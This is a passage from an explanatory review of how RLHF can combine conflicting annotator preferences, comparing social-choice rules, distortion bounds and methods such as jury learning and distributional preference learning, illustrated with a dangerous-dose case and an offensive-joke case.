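A floor gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated its effects for 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, using a statistical model of each annotator's preferences. Without a floor, some people ended up worse off than they would have been with answers chosen at random. A floor prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everyone else's, so the veto problem appears with real preferences too.

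### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Max-min changes whose benefit counts most. Another group of methods changes how answers are compared, because majority preferences can form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people and three colours. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob's order is green, red, blue, and Carla's is blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Whichever colour a model gives, two of the three people would have preferred the same other colour.

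A single score per answer cannot represent the cycle. In theory, standard training would give all three colours the same score, but small random variations in training would make one score slightly higher, and strong optimization would then magnify the difference.

A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture of answers beats it in expected majority support. The margin of y over z is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer z, and the lottery's average margin against any rival must be zero or more. In the colour example, the lottery gives each colour a one-third chance. Against red, it draws blue a third of the time and loses by one third, draws green a third of the time and wins by one third, and draws red the rest of the time and ties, so its average margin is zero.

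In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so the probabilities don't measure each answer's support. Suppose 55 percent prefer red to blue, 60 percent prefer blue to green and 65 percent prefer green to red. Red gets a one-third chance, blue one half and green only one sixth, although green beats red by the widest margin of the three contests.

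No one can list all the answers a language model might give, so Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery through a game. Two policies each answer a prompt, and a preference model estimates which answer people would prefer. Training repeatedly improves a policy's win rate against versions of itself until no opponent can beat it more than half the time. When both players use that policy, the game is at a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing strategy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this approximation holds, and in controlled experiments Nash learning handled cyclic preferences more reliably than standard RLHF.

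A maximal lottery does not protect a minority when one answer beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions about preferences, that the equilibrium can be a single answer exactly when such a winner exists. A majority of 51 percent is enough. In the earlier example, 51 percent of annotators rank A first and 49 percent rank it last. Against a policy that always gives A, answering A ties and any other answer wins only 49 percent of the time, so the maximal lottery always gives A. Borda scoring selects the compromise B.

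Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which softens the result. If two answers start out equally likely, the equilibrium odds are exp(m/(2τ)), where m is the margin between them and τ is the strength of the penalty. At τ = 0.1, a 51 to 49 split gives odds of 1.1 to 1, and Case B's 80 to 20 split gives 20 to 1. At τ = 0.001, even the 51 to 49 split gives about 22,000 to 1.

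Maximal lotteries have an advantage over Borda scoring when a model writes many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that exact copies do not affect the lottery, but near-copies can, no matter how similar they are.

### Giving each view its share

Random dictatorship is the simplest rule that guarantees a minority some influence. It draws one person at random and gives that person's preferred answer. In Case B, the model would give the joke 80 percent of the time and the neutral reply 20 percent.

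The next table compares this with the other rules when there are two answers, and each side values its own favourite at 1 and the other at 0. It shows how often the model gives the minority's favourite, with no drift penalty except in the last row, which assumes that both answers start out equally likely:

| Rule | Minority of 49% | Minority of 20% | Minority of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 50% |
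| Random dictatorship | 49% | 20% | 3% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard training, β = 5 | 45% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

Random dictatorship gives small groups some influence but no veto. Its main drawback is that it overlooks compromises. If a third answer were worth 0.9 to everyone but was nobody's favourite, the rule would never choose it. In the 80 to 20 case, the majority would receive 0.8 on average and the minority 0.2, when both could have had 0.9. The rule is also a poor choice for Case A, as is any policy that matches the annotators' split when most of them are wrong.

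This rule does not require a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, a single model can match the rule's average effect on everyone, exactly or as closely as desired. They also find that ordinary training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which training with β = 1 reproduced the 80 to 20 split. The result assumes that the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities the fitted scores imply, and it fails when stronger optimization exaggerates the scores.

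### Bridging between opposed groups

Bridging rules rank items by how much people who usually disagree both approve of them. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that the system uses to predict rater u's rating of note n:

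predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is the rater's tendency to call notes helpful. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the support that a shared viewpoint does not explain. The system shows a note publicly if i_n is at least 0.40. When fitting the formula, it penalizes i_u and i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoint numbers, so it attributes support to viewpoint where it can.

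Suppose people rated the joke in Case B this way, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. Suppose also that μ is 0.3, the 80 are at +1 on the scale and the 20 are at −1, and we ignore the penalties and differences between raters. The formula then fits the ratings exactly with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.2, so the joke fails. It would fail even if the 80 were 800, because the size of each side doesn't affect the result. A neutral reply that everyone approved of would have an i_n of 0.7 and pass.

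This protection depends on which disagreement the scale captures. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X's system uses a single dimension of viewpoint to avoid finding false patterns in limited data. If that dimension is political and the 20 objectors are spread evenly along it, the formula cannot represent them as a separate side. It then fits the joke with i_n = 0.5, which is high enough for the joke to pass.

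Bridging also excludes views that only one side holds, even when they are correct. If the three nurses in Case A rated a warning about the dose as helpful and the other 97 annotators did not, the warning would not appear. The nurses might also be penalized, because raters who call a note helpful may receive negative feedback if the system classifies it as not helpful, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). This gives raters a reason to guess the result instead of reporting what they know. Bridging can also select only from notes that people have written. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, points out that topics and languages without volunteers get no notes.

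*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests using bridging to train a language model that writes notes. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate each note. The reward would be i_n, the note's helpfulness score after adjusting for raters' viewpoints, calculated from those predictions. The language model would learn to avoid statements that one side rejects. That may suit jokes, but a medical assistant trained this way could learn to leave out any warning that most people do not understand.

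### Why annotators may exaggerate

All these rules rely on annotators to report their preferences honestly. If annotators care about the final model and know how the developer will combine their judgments, some rules give them a reason to misreport their preferences.

Suppose the developer in Case B averages ratings from 0 to 1. The 80 rate the joke 0.6 and the neutral reply 0.4, while the 20 honestly rate them 0.3 and 0.7. The joke wins by 0.54 to 0.46. If the 20 exaggerate and rate them 0 and 1, the neutral reply wins by 0.52 to 0.48. The 80 can respond by rating the joke 1 and the reply 0. The joke then wins by 0.8 to 0.2, but the ratings no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

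Under Borda scoring, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example where 51 percent rank A, B, C and 49 percent rank B, C, A, the winner is B. If the 51 percent falsely rank C above B, the Borda scores become 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, and A wins.

Max-min can reward a group for understating how much it values an answer. Suppose answer 1 is worth 1.0 to the majority and 0.3 to the minority, and answer 2 is worth 0.6 to both. The rule chooses answer 2. If the majority claims that answer 2 is worth only 0.2 to it, the rule chooses answer 1, so the majority gets 1.0 instead of 0.6 and the minority gets 0.3 instead of 0.6.

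*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that annotators can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximizes average welfare. It also shows that one dishonest annotator can make the second method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, that annotator disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

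An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof rule with k annotators cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. With 100 annotators, that is 1 percent. This is a worst-case limit, but collecting more data does not remove it.

One proposed rule is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates the weight each annotator gives to every feature of an answer, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even under unfavourable estimates of those medians. An annotator whose weight is above the median cannot move it by reporting an even higher weight. The strategyproofness guarantee requires that a policy can vary each feature independently. The rule approaches the best average welfare only as the numbers of annotators and comparisons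 grow.

The median also removes the influence of sincere, strong minority feelings. Suppose four people give boldness in jokes a weight of 1 and a fifth gives it −5. The average is −0.2, so a rule based on averages would avoid bold jokes. The median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the fifth person's weight were −500.

Wojtowicz and colleagues identified a family of rules that are fully strategyproof when preferences are weighted sums of known features. These rules settle each question separately, based only on which answer each person prefers, not how strongly. More support for an answer can never reduce its chance of being chosen. Random dictatorship belongs to this family. A person's report matters only if the draw selects that person, and then an honest report brings the best result. The developer has to fix everyone's chance of selection before seeing the reports.

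Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible average welfare because it ignores how strongly people feel. The worst cases arise when a small group feels very strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. The researchers did not generally find this pattern in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the rule lost only a limited share of welfare. But Case B would fit the pattern if the joke deeply hurt the 20 objectors and only mildly amused the other 80.

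## What pairwise choices cannot reveal under any rule

Random dictatorship can go wrong because it ignores how strongly people feel. A developer who wants a rule that takes this into account and meets a few other reasonable requirements faces two obstacles. First, some of the requirements conflict, so every rule has to give up at least one. Second, a pairwise comparison records which answer someone chose but not how much they cared, so a rule that uses only these comparisons cannot account for strength of feeling.

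### Requirements that conflict

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that combine many people's rankings into one. Conitzer and colleagues set out the conditions he wanted such a rule to meet:

1. It gives a result for every possible set of rankings.
2. The result is a complete and consistent ranking. If it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
3. If everyone ranks A above B, so does the result.
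4. The order of A and B in the result depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on where they put C. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which the same person's preferences always prevail.

Conitzer and colleagues note that Abhilash Mishra applied the theorem to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), Dai and Fleisig warn against naively concluding that direct public input can't work. They argue that which conditions matter depends on the decision.

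The usual solution is to drop the fourth condition, as standard training already does. In the earlier example with the 51 to 49 split, A would rank first if B were the only alternative, but adding C puts B first.

Giving up a condition leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
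| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda scoring puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which breaks a majority cycle by dropping its narrowest win, puts B first.

Dai and Fleisig also point out that RLHF differs greatly from an election. Voters rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas annotators see a few samples from an unlimited supply of possible answers, and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. Some election requirements, such as the one that a majority's first choice must win, no longer serve a purpose because training doesn't have to pick a single winner. They also think strategic voting is a less pressing concern in RLHF. That may be too optimistic, since Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one dishonest annotator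 can badly distort a method that maximizes average welfare.

The theorem still applies despite these differences. A reward model's scores put all answers in a complete and consistent order, so the other three conditions still conflict. But a developer has less reason to insist on conditions designed for elections.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't explain why the 20 objectors lose in Case B. When the only options are the joke and a neutral reply, majority rule meets all four of the theorem's conditions but can still choose the answer that does less good.

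### The same choices from different feelings

Suppose the joke mildly amuses the 80, who prefer it to the neutral reply by 0.1 on a scale of benefit from 0 to 1. It hurts the 20 badly, and they prefer the neutral reply by 0.9. The joke wins 80 percent of the choices, but its average benefit is lower:

0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10

If the 80 had preferred the joke by 0.9 and the 20 had objected by only 0.1, the votes would have been the same, but the joke would have come out ahead by 0.70. The neutral reply does more good on average whenever the objectors feel more than four times as strongly as the others, and the vote count doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

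An even split is just as ambiguous. Each answer gets about half the votes if everyone is indifferent and picks at random, but also if half the people love the first answer and hate the second while the other half feel the reverse. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which two answers have the same average value. One is worth 2 to everybody, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. A rule that prioritizes the worse-off should prefer the first answer, but a single comparison from each person cannot reveal which answer divides them.

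People's choices are also somewhat random, and this can help. Someone with a weak preference will sometimes pick the other answer, while someone with a strong preference rarely will. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the joke with probability σ(η × d), where d is how much more they benefit from the joke than from the neutral reply. The number η measures how sharply choices follow preferences. With the benefits from Case B, the choices come out as follows:

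| η | One of the 80 picks the joke | One of the 20 picks the joke | Joke's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 48% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | under 0.1% | 58% |
| 50 | 99% | under 0.1% | 79% |

At η = 1 the joke narrowly loses, which is the right result on average. The 80 are choosing almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel. As η rises, a preference of 0.1 decides a vote almost as reliably as a preference of 0.9, and the vote becomes a headcount.

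*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably rank answers by average benefit from anonymous comparisons (data that doesn't show which judgments came from the same person), however many are collected. One proof replaces 99 percent of any population with people who get nothing from any answer and choose by tossing a coin. The remaining 1 percent keep the original mix of preferences but feel them 100 times as strongly. Every answer's average benefit stays the same, but every answer now wins between 49.5 and 50.5 percent of its comparisons. Making the committed group smaller and its feelings correspondingly stronger brings the data arbitrarily close to pure coin tosses.

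### How much a rule can lose

That argument lets feelings grow without limit. If benefits have a ceiling, a rule may still do fairly well, and researchers measure its worst case with a quantity called distortion. Halpern and colleagues define it for benefits between 0 and 1:

distortion = the largest possible value of (best achievable average benefit ÷ average benefit under the rule)

The maximum is taken over every set of individual benefits that could have produced the observed choices, and a distortion of 1 is perfect. In Case B, suppose each person gets nothing from the answer they like less. The average benefit is then 0.08 for the joke and 0.18 for the neutral reply, so a rule that picks the joke misses an answer with 2.25 times the average benefit. If people always choose the answer they prefer, the same votes are consistent with much larger ratios. For example, the 80 might value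 the joke at 0.001 and the 20 might value the neutral reply at 1, which would make the ratio 250. Dai and Fleisig cite a proof that the distortion of Borda scoring has no upper limit in single-winner elections.

Randomness in people's choices puts a limit on it, because people who barely care will not vote 80 to 20 for anything. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang worked out the limits in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), assuming that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same η. Halpern and colleagues report the results for large η:

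- If each annotator makes one comparison, every rule has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2.
- Nash learning, which trains a policy to hold its own in comparisons with any rival, has a worst case of about η/2. No other rule can improve on that guarantee.
- Standard RLHF without the penalty for drifting from the original model has a worst case of at least about η and at most some constant times η².

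For η = 20, this means a factor of about 10 for Nash learning and at least about 20 for standard RLHF.

A factor of η/2 can arise when a small minority has strong feelings. With η = 20, suppose 1 percent of people value the neutral reply at 1 and the joke at 0. The other 99 percent value the joke at about 0.001 and the neutral reply at 0. They pick the joke 50.5 percent of the time, just enough to outvote the 1 percent. Nash learning without a drift penalty then always gives the joke, for an average benefit of 0.001. The neutral reply would have averaged 0.01, ten times as much.

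A coin toss would do better here. With two answers it always achieves at least half of the best average, so the general limit of η/2 must come from cases with many possible answers, as with language models. The guarantee for Nash learning covers only the average over everyone, so the rule can be the best possible by that standard and still give no weight to the preferences of a 49 percent minority.

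Distortion describes the worst case, and ordinary losses can be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. With Bradley–Terry choices and η = 1, the medium summary beats each of the others by 50.3 to 49.7 percent, so both Borda scoring and a maximal lottery select it. Its average benefit is 1, compared with 1.33 for either of the others.

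They also found such a reversal in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people on how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four options ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda scoring favoured the third, while average benefit favoured the fourth. But Pew had not asked respondents how much they cared, so the researchers inferred each political group's strength of feeling by applying a formula to its answers.

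### What richer questions add

Asking each person a second question can supply some of the missing information. Two groups may both split 50 to 50 on a pair, one because its members choose at random and the other because its members hold strong opposing views. If everyone judges the same pair again, people in the first group repeat their choice half the time, while people in the second repeat it nearly every time.

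Halpern and colleagues describe studies by two research teams, led by Keertana Chidambaram and Luise Ge, of models in which each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. In these models, one comparison per person is not enough to apply rules that favour the worse-off. Under some further conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person, which need not be of the same pair, are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then apply max-min or any other welfare rule. The condition that the features are known is demanding. If the 20 object to an old slur and no feature captures it, extra comparisons will not reveal their objection.

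Shirali and colleagues use paired judgments for a more modest purpose. Direct preference optimization treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of an average person. The two differ when people's preferences vary. Their correction needs only a dataset in which each judgment comes with another by the same person:

1. Train a model to predict the chance that one person makes both of two given choices.
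2. Use it to estimate the chance that a person would choose the joke twice in a row, and subtract the square of the joke's overall share. The result measures how much people differ.
3. Convert this into the variance of the benefits, and add a term for it to the formula that predicts choices.

For the benefits in Case B with η = 2, the joke's true average disadvantage is 0.10. Ordinary training on unlimited data would estimate it at 0.064. With the exact variance, the correction raises the estimate to 0.076, which is still well short of the true value. Shirali and colleagues report that a stronger correction than their theory suggests worked better in their experiments.

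Another option is to show people three answers and ask for the best. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison is a tie, as it would be in a population where all six possible rankings were equally common. When asked for the best of three, the first population never picks B, while the second picks it a third of the time. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026), cited by Halpern and colleagues, shows that best-of-three choices reveal essentially everything about the preferences in its model, again under structural conditions. The full rankings that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT contain more information than a best-of-three choice, but training loses some of it by treating each ranking as a set of separate pairs.

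Halpern and colleagues also mention research on response times, which can indicate how strongly someone prefers the answer they chose. A developer who uses response times has to assume that delays don't come mainly from other causes. In Case A, a nurse who stops to check a dosing table may take the longest even though her objection is the strongest.

The most direct way to measure strength of feeling is to ask for a rating, as PRISM did with its slider. But annotators may exaggerate their ratings, and the strategyproof rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues identified avoid this only by ignoring strength of feeling. Ratings also need a common scale, because a person who uses the ends of the slider freely will seem to care more than one who stays near the middle. The Bradley–Terry model has a similar weakness, since it treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger feeling.

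### Why a correct method may throw dissent away

Shirali and colleagues also considered a developer with much better data. Suppose the population consists of a few equally large types of people, and one person of each type judges every pair of answers. The researchers looked for a loss that trains the policy directly and is consistent, meaning that training on unlimited data produces the policy with the highest average benefit after accounting for the drift penalty.

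Such a loss exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry formula. If each type chooses independently, then

P(all choose the joke) ÷ P(all choose the neutral reply) = exp(η × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ))

The sum in the exponent is the average difference in benefit multiplied by the number of types, so unanimous verdicts reveal this average, but the overall vote does not.

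Suppose Case B has five types, four of which prefer the joke by 0.1 while the fifth prefers the neutral reply by 0.9. At η = 5 the overall vote is a tie. Unanimous verdicts correctly favour the neutral reply, by about 12 to 1. But all five types agree on only 2.2 percent of comparisons like this one, and the method discards the rest.

Shirali and colleagues proved that a better loss cannot avoid this. With more than three types of annotator and Bradley–Terry choices, every consistent loss for direct training must discard all comparisons on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to train directly must choose between a method that finds the right average and one that uses the data efficiently. Developers can still use the disagreements if they train a separate reward model for each type, on all of that type's judgments, and then average the scores. This takes more training and storage,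 and it requires knowing each annotator's type.

### What strength of feeling leaves out

Knowing how strongly people feel could reverse the result in Case B, but probably not in Case A. Suppose the 97 prefer the answer with the dangerous dose to a safer one by 0.1, and the three nurses prefer the safer one by 0.9. The dangerous answer still has the higher average, because 0.97 × 0.1 is 0.097 and 0.03 × 0.9 is 0.027. For the safer answer to win, the nurses would have to feel more than 32 times as strongly as the others.

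A measure of preference strength records how much people care, given what they believe, but not why they believe it or whether they are right. A nurse who knows the danger and an annotator who has confused two drugs could therefore give identical ratings.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that feedback should be natural to give, informative and usable in training. In 2024 they judged that open-ended comments met only the first two requirements. They proposed training a language model to convert comments into numerical ratings, which developers could then combine by any rule. If a nurse wrote that the dose in an answer endangers kidney patients, the model would give that answer a low rating. Someone who saw only the rating would not know about the kidney risk, so they could not check the nurse's claim or look for the same mistake in answers about other drugs.

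## Models that represent disagreement instead of settling it

Converting a nurse's comment into a rating loses her reason. Standard training then combines her rating with others into a single score, so it is lost too. Some models keep different judgments separate for longer by predicting what share of people would object to an answer, how particular annotators would judge it, or what an individual user would prefer. The developer still has to decide what to do when these predictions conflict, but can see the conflict before deciding.

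Most of these methods predate 2025, and researchers tested them on models much smaller than today's assistants. The results are better evidence of how each method behaves than of how well it would work now.

### Predicting the share who object

The simplest change is to train on soft labels instead of majority labels. In Case B, the joke's label would be 80 percent "harmless" and 20 percent "degrading". A classifier reads the joke and outputs p, the probability that an annotator would call it degrading. If q is the share of annotators who did, training minimizes

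−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. With three annotators per joke, a single soft label can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. Over many similar jokes these labels average 20 percent, so the model can still learn the right share, which majority voting would roughly halve.

Soft labels did not improve accuracy in the HateXplain experiment. However, *Dealing with Disagreements* cites other work in which training models to predict soft labels as an extra task improved accuracy, even at identifying parts of speech, where people disagree less.

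A soft label, like the score gap in standard training, doesn't show who disagreed, so a developer can't use it to find out what a particular group thinks.

### Predicting each annotator's judgment

*Dealing with Disagreements* describes a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. The researchers used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled them as hate speech or not, with at least three people judging each post. A single copy of BERT converts a post into a list of numbers, and a separate final layer for each annotator turns that list into a prediction of that person's label. Training adds up the errors only on labels the annotators gave. The model can then predict how each of the 18 annotators would label any post.

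A majority vote among these predictions matched the annotators' actual majority somewhat better than a model trained on majority labels did, with F1 scores of 59.5 and 57.3 respectively. (F1 measures both how many hateful posts a model finds and how many of the posts it flags are hateful, and 100 is perfect.) Eighteen separate models scored only 53.5, because each learned from just one person's labels.

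The researchers suggest that majority labels contain contradictions. If different panels judge two posts with the same insulting phrase, one may be labelled hate speech and the other not. Each annotator's own labels are probably more consistent, which gives the model a clearer pattern to learn.

The separate predictions also help to identify disputed posts. If a share v of the predictions are "hate speech", their variance is v(1 − v), which ranges from 0 to 0.25. This variance tracked actual disagreement between annotators better than an ordinary model's confidence did. It averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a developer could send high-variance posts to a human moderator. The same check would work better for Case B than for Case A. The 80 to 20 split in Case B has a variance of 0.16, but the 97 to 3 split in Case A has a variance of only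 0.03, so the dangerous dose would look undisputed.

Annotators who have labelled few items are harder to model. The researchers also tested their model on Reddit posts that 82 people had labelled for emotions. Twenty-nine had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels, and six fewer than 100. Some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their layers had no positive examples to learn from. On four of the six emotions, the model did worse than one trained on majority labels. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

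Dropping annotators who gave few labels may help the average, but it can remove the rare groups the method is supposed to represent. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead groups annotators who tend to agree and pools their labels. In Case A, however, this grouping could merge the nurses with the 97, as max-min training might.

### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict individual judgments, a developer can choose whose judgments count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this using 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. The model learns to predict how a particular annotator will rate a comment, much as a film service predicts how a viewer will rate a film. Its inputs are the comment, the annotator's identity, and traits such as gender, race and political affiliation.

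The developer then assigns the seats on a jury, such as six women and six men. For each new comment, the program works as follows:

1. Draw annotators at random who fit the description of each seat.
2. Predict how each of them would rate the comment, and average the predictions.
3. Repeat this with 100 different juries of the same composition, and return the median result.

The model's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made one prediction for everyone. The improvement was largest for Black annotators' ratings, where the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

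Most of the improvement came from information about individual annotators, not from assuming that all members of a group think alike. When Gordon and colleagues removed the annotators' identities, leaving the model with only their groups, the error rose to 0.81. The interface also shows how each simulated juror compares with other members of the same group. It does not fill seats for groups with too few annotators, which avoids presenting a handful of people as representative of a whole group but leaves the smallest groups without a seat.

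The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary social media platform. Sixteen of these juries changed an average of 13.6 percent of the standard model's decisions about which comments were toxic. Most of the changed decisions were about comments that annotators were more likely to disagree on. The choice of jury therefore affects the outcome, but these figures don't show whether the new decisions were better.

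In Case A, the developer could reserve jury seats for nurses or kidney specialists. Gordon and colleagues describe juries whose membership depends on the topic, so every question about drug doses could go to people with clinical training. That would help even if nobody had foreseen the kidney problem. But if the nurses are outnumbered by other clinicians who don't know about it, they can still lose the vote. Simulated jurors only vote, so a nurse can't explain the danger to the others as she could on a real jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out deliberation.

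In Case B, the majority of a 12-person jury drawn at random would find the joke degrading less than half a percent of the time. If the developer gives seven seats to members of the religious community who object to the joke, the jury will reject it every time. The developer can therefore determine the result by assigning the seats. But with this dataset, the developer couldn't reserve seats for the community, because the data did not record the annotators' religion.

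Gordon and colleagues leave open who should choose the jury. Their system lets one developer decide, whereas in an American court opposing sides argue over who may sit on the jury. They warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform could use a simulated jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the people affected challenge it. This makes the choice visible but doesn't give those people power to change it.

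### Predicting a spread of scores

Jury learning requires data on who gave each rating, which many preference datasets do not record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows why this matters with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks users which answers they prefer, and most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts students who rely on such advice to afford college.

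The reward model sees the answers but not the users' incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but that the model doesn't receive. Their method, distributional preference learning, uses the same anonymous comparisons as standard training, but it predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version gives every answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely opinions vary. The predicted chance that answer a beats answer b is

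Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Training chooses the means and deviations that best predict people's choices.

Anonymous votes can reveal a spread because an answer that loses surprisingly often to weak rivals and wins surprisingly often against strong ones probably divides people. Suppose an answer has a mean of 0, and its rivals all have a standard deviation of 1. If the answer's standard deviation is also 1, it beats a rival with a mean of −2 in 92 percent of comparisons and a rival with a mean of 2 in 8 percent. If its standard deviation is 3, those figures become 74 percent and 26 percent.

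A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two separate groups of opinions that a normal distribution would merge into one.

The researchers tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. They trained models on all the comparisons without indicating which question the annotators had answered. For the version with means and deviations, the text of the answers explained 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 percent for a model trained on helpfulness alone and 77 percent for one trained on harmlessness alone. The drop correctly indicated that something outside the text, in this case the question asked, was affecting people's choices.

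They then used the spread to make a reward model more cautious, by replacing each answer's average score with the score at the lowest 1 percent of its predicted range. They tested this on pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.4 percent for the version with fixed scores when it used cautious scoring. That version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the standard model. Predicting a spread did not help by itself, since the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time when it used average scores.

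Cautious scoring could protect the nurses' objection in Case A. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1. The 97 give the dangerous dose a 1, and the nurses give it −1. Everyone gives a safer answer 0.7. The dangerous answer has the higher average, at 0.94, but the lowest 1 percent of its scores are −1, so the safer answer wins under cautious scoring. Two annotators who misread a safe answer would block it in the same way. The method therefore gives a few objectors the same kind of veto as max-min training does, whether or not they are right. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

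### Inferring an individual user's preferences

A spread of scores shows that people disagree, but not which view a particular user holds. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, tried to infer this from a few of the user's own choices. Their method doesn't need demographic information, but its training data must show which comparisons came from the same person.

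1. A network called an encoder reads several comparisons by one person and estimates z, a short list of numbers that summarizes what the person seems to prefer. It gives a range of likely values instead of a single guess.
2. The reward model scores each answer using z as well as the text. The chance that this person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different score for each kind of user.
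3. Training adjusts both networks to predict the person's choices. A penalty keeps the estimates of z close to a common starting distribution unless the choices give good reason to depart from it.
4. The policy then learns to write answers that suit different values of z. For a new user, the system estimates z from a few comparisons.

The researchers report that their reward models predicted preferences 10 to 25 percent better than earlier methods on language tasks with conflicting preferences. They also found that the system needed fewer comparisons to learn about a user when it chose the most informative ones to ask about. This helps when data from a rare user is sparse, because each choice provides more information.

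With this method, the college chatbot could mention the Pell Grant only to students whose choices suggest that they worry about costs, so it would not have to trade one group's benefit against the other's. But a student who has never heard of grants may have made no choices that suggest an interest in them. The encoder could then misclassify her as a typical high-income user, causing the chatbot to leave out the information she needs.

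Personalization can also confirm what users already think, because it treats their past choices as the standard for a good answer. In Case A, a user who usually prefers short, reassuring answers might get the dose without the kidney warning. The reward model could predict that user's preference perfectly and still give a dangerous answer a high score.

Case B suits personalization better. A member of the religious community could get a neutral reply, while users who seem to like the joke would still get it. This would satisfy someone who doesn't want to see the joke, but not someone who objects to the assistant telling it to anyone.

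### Newer models of a divided population

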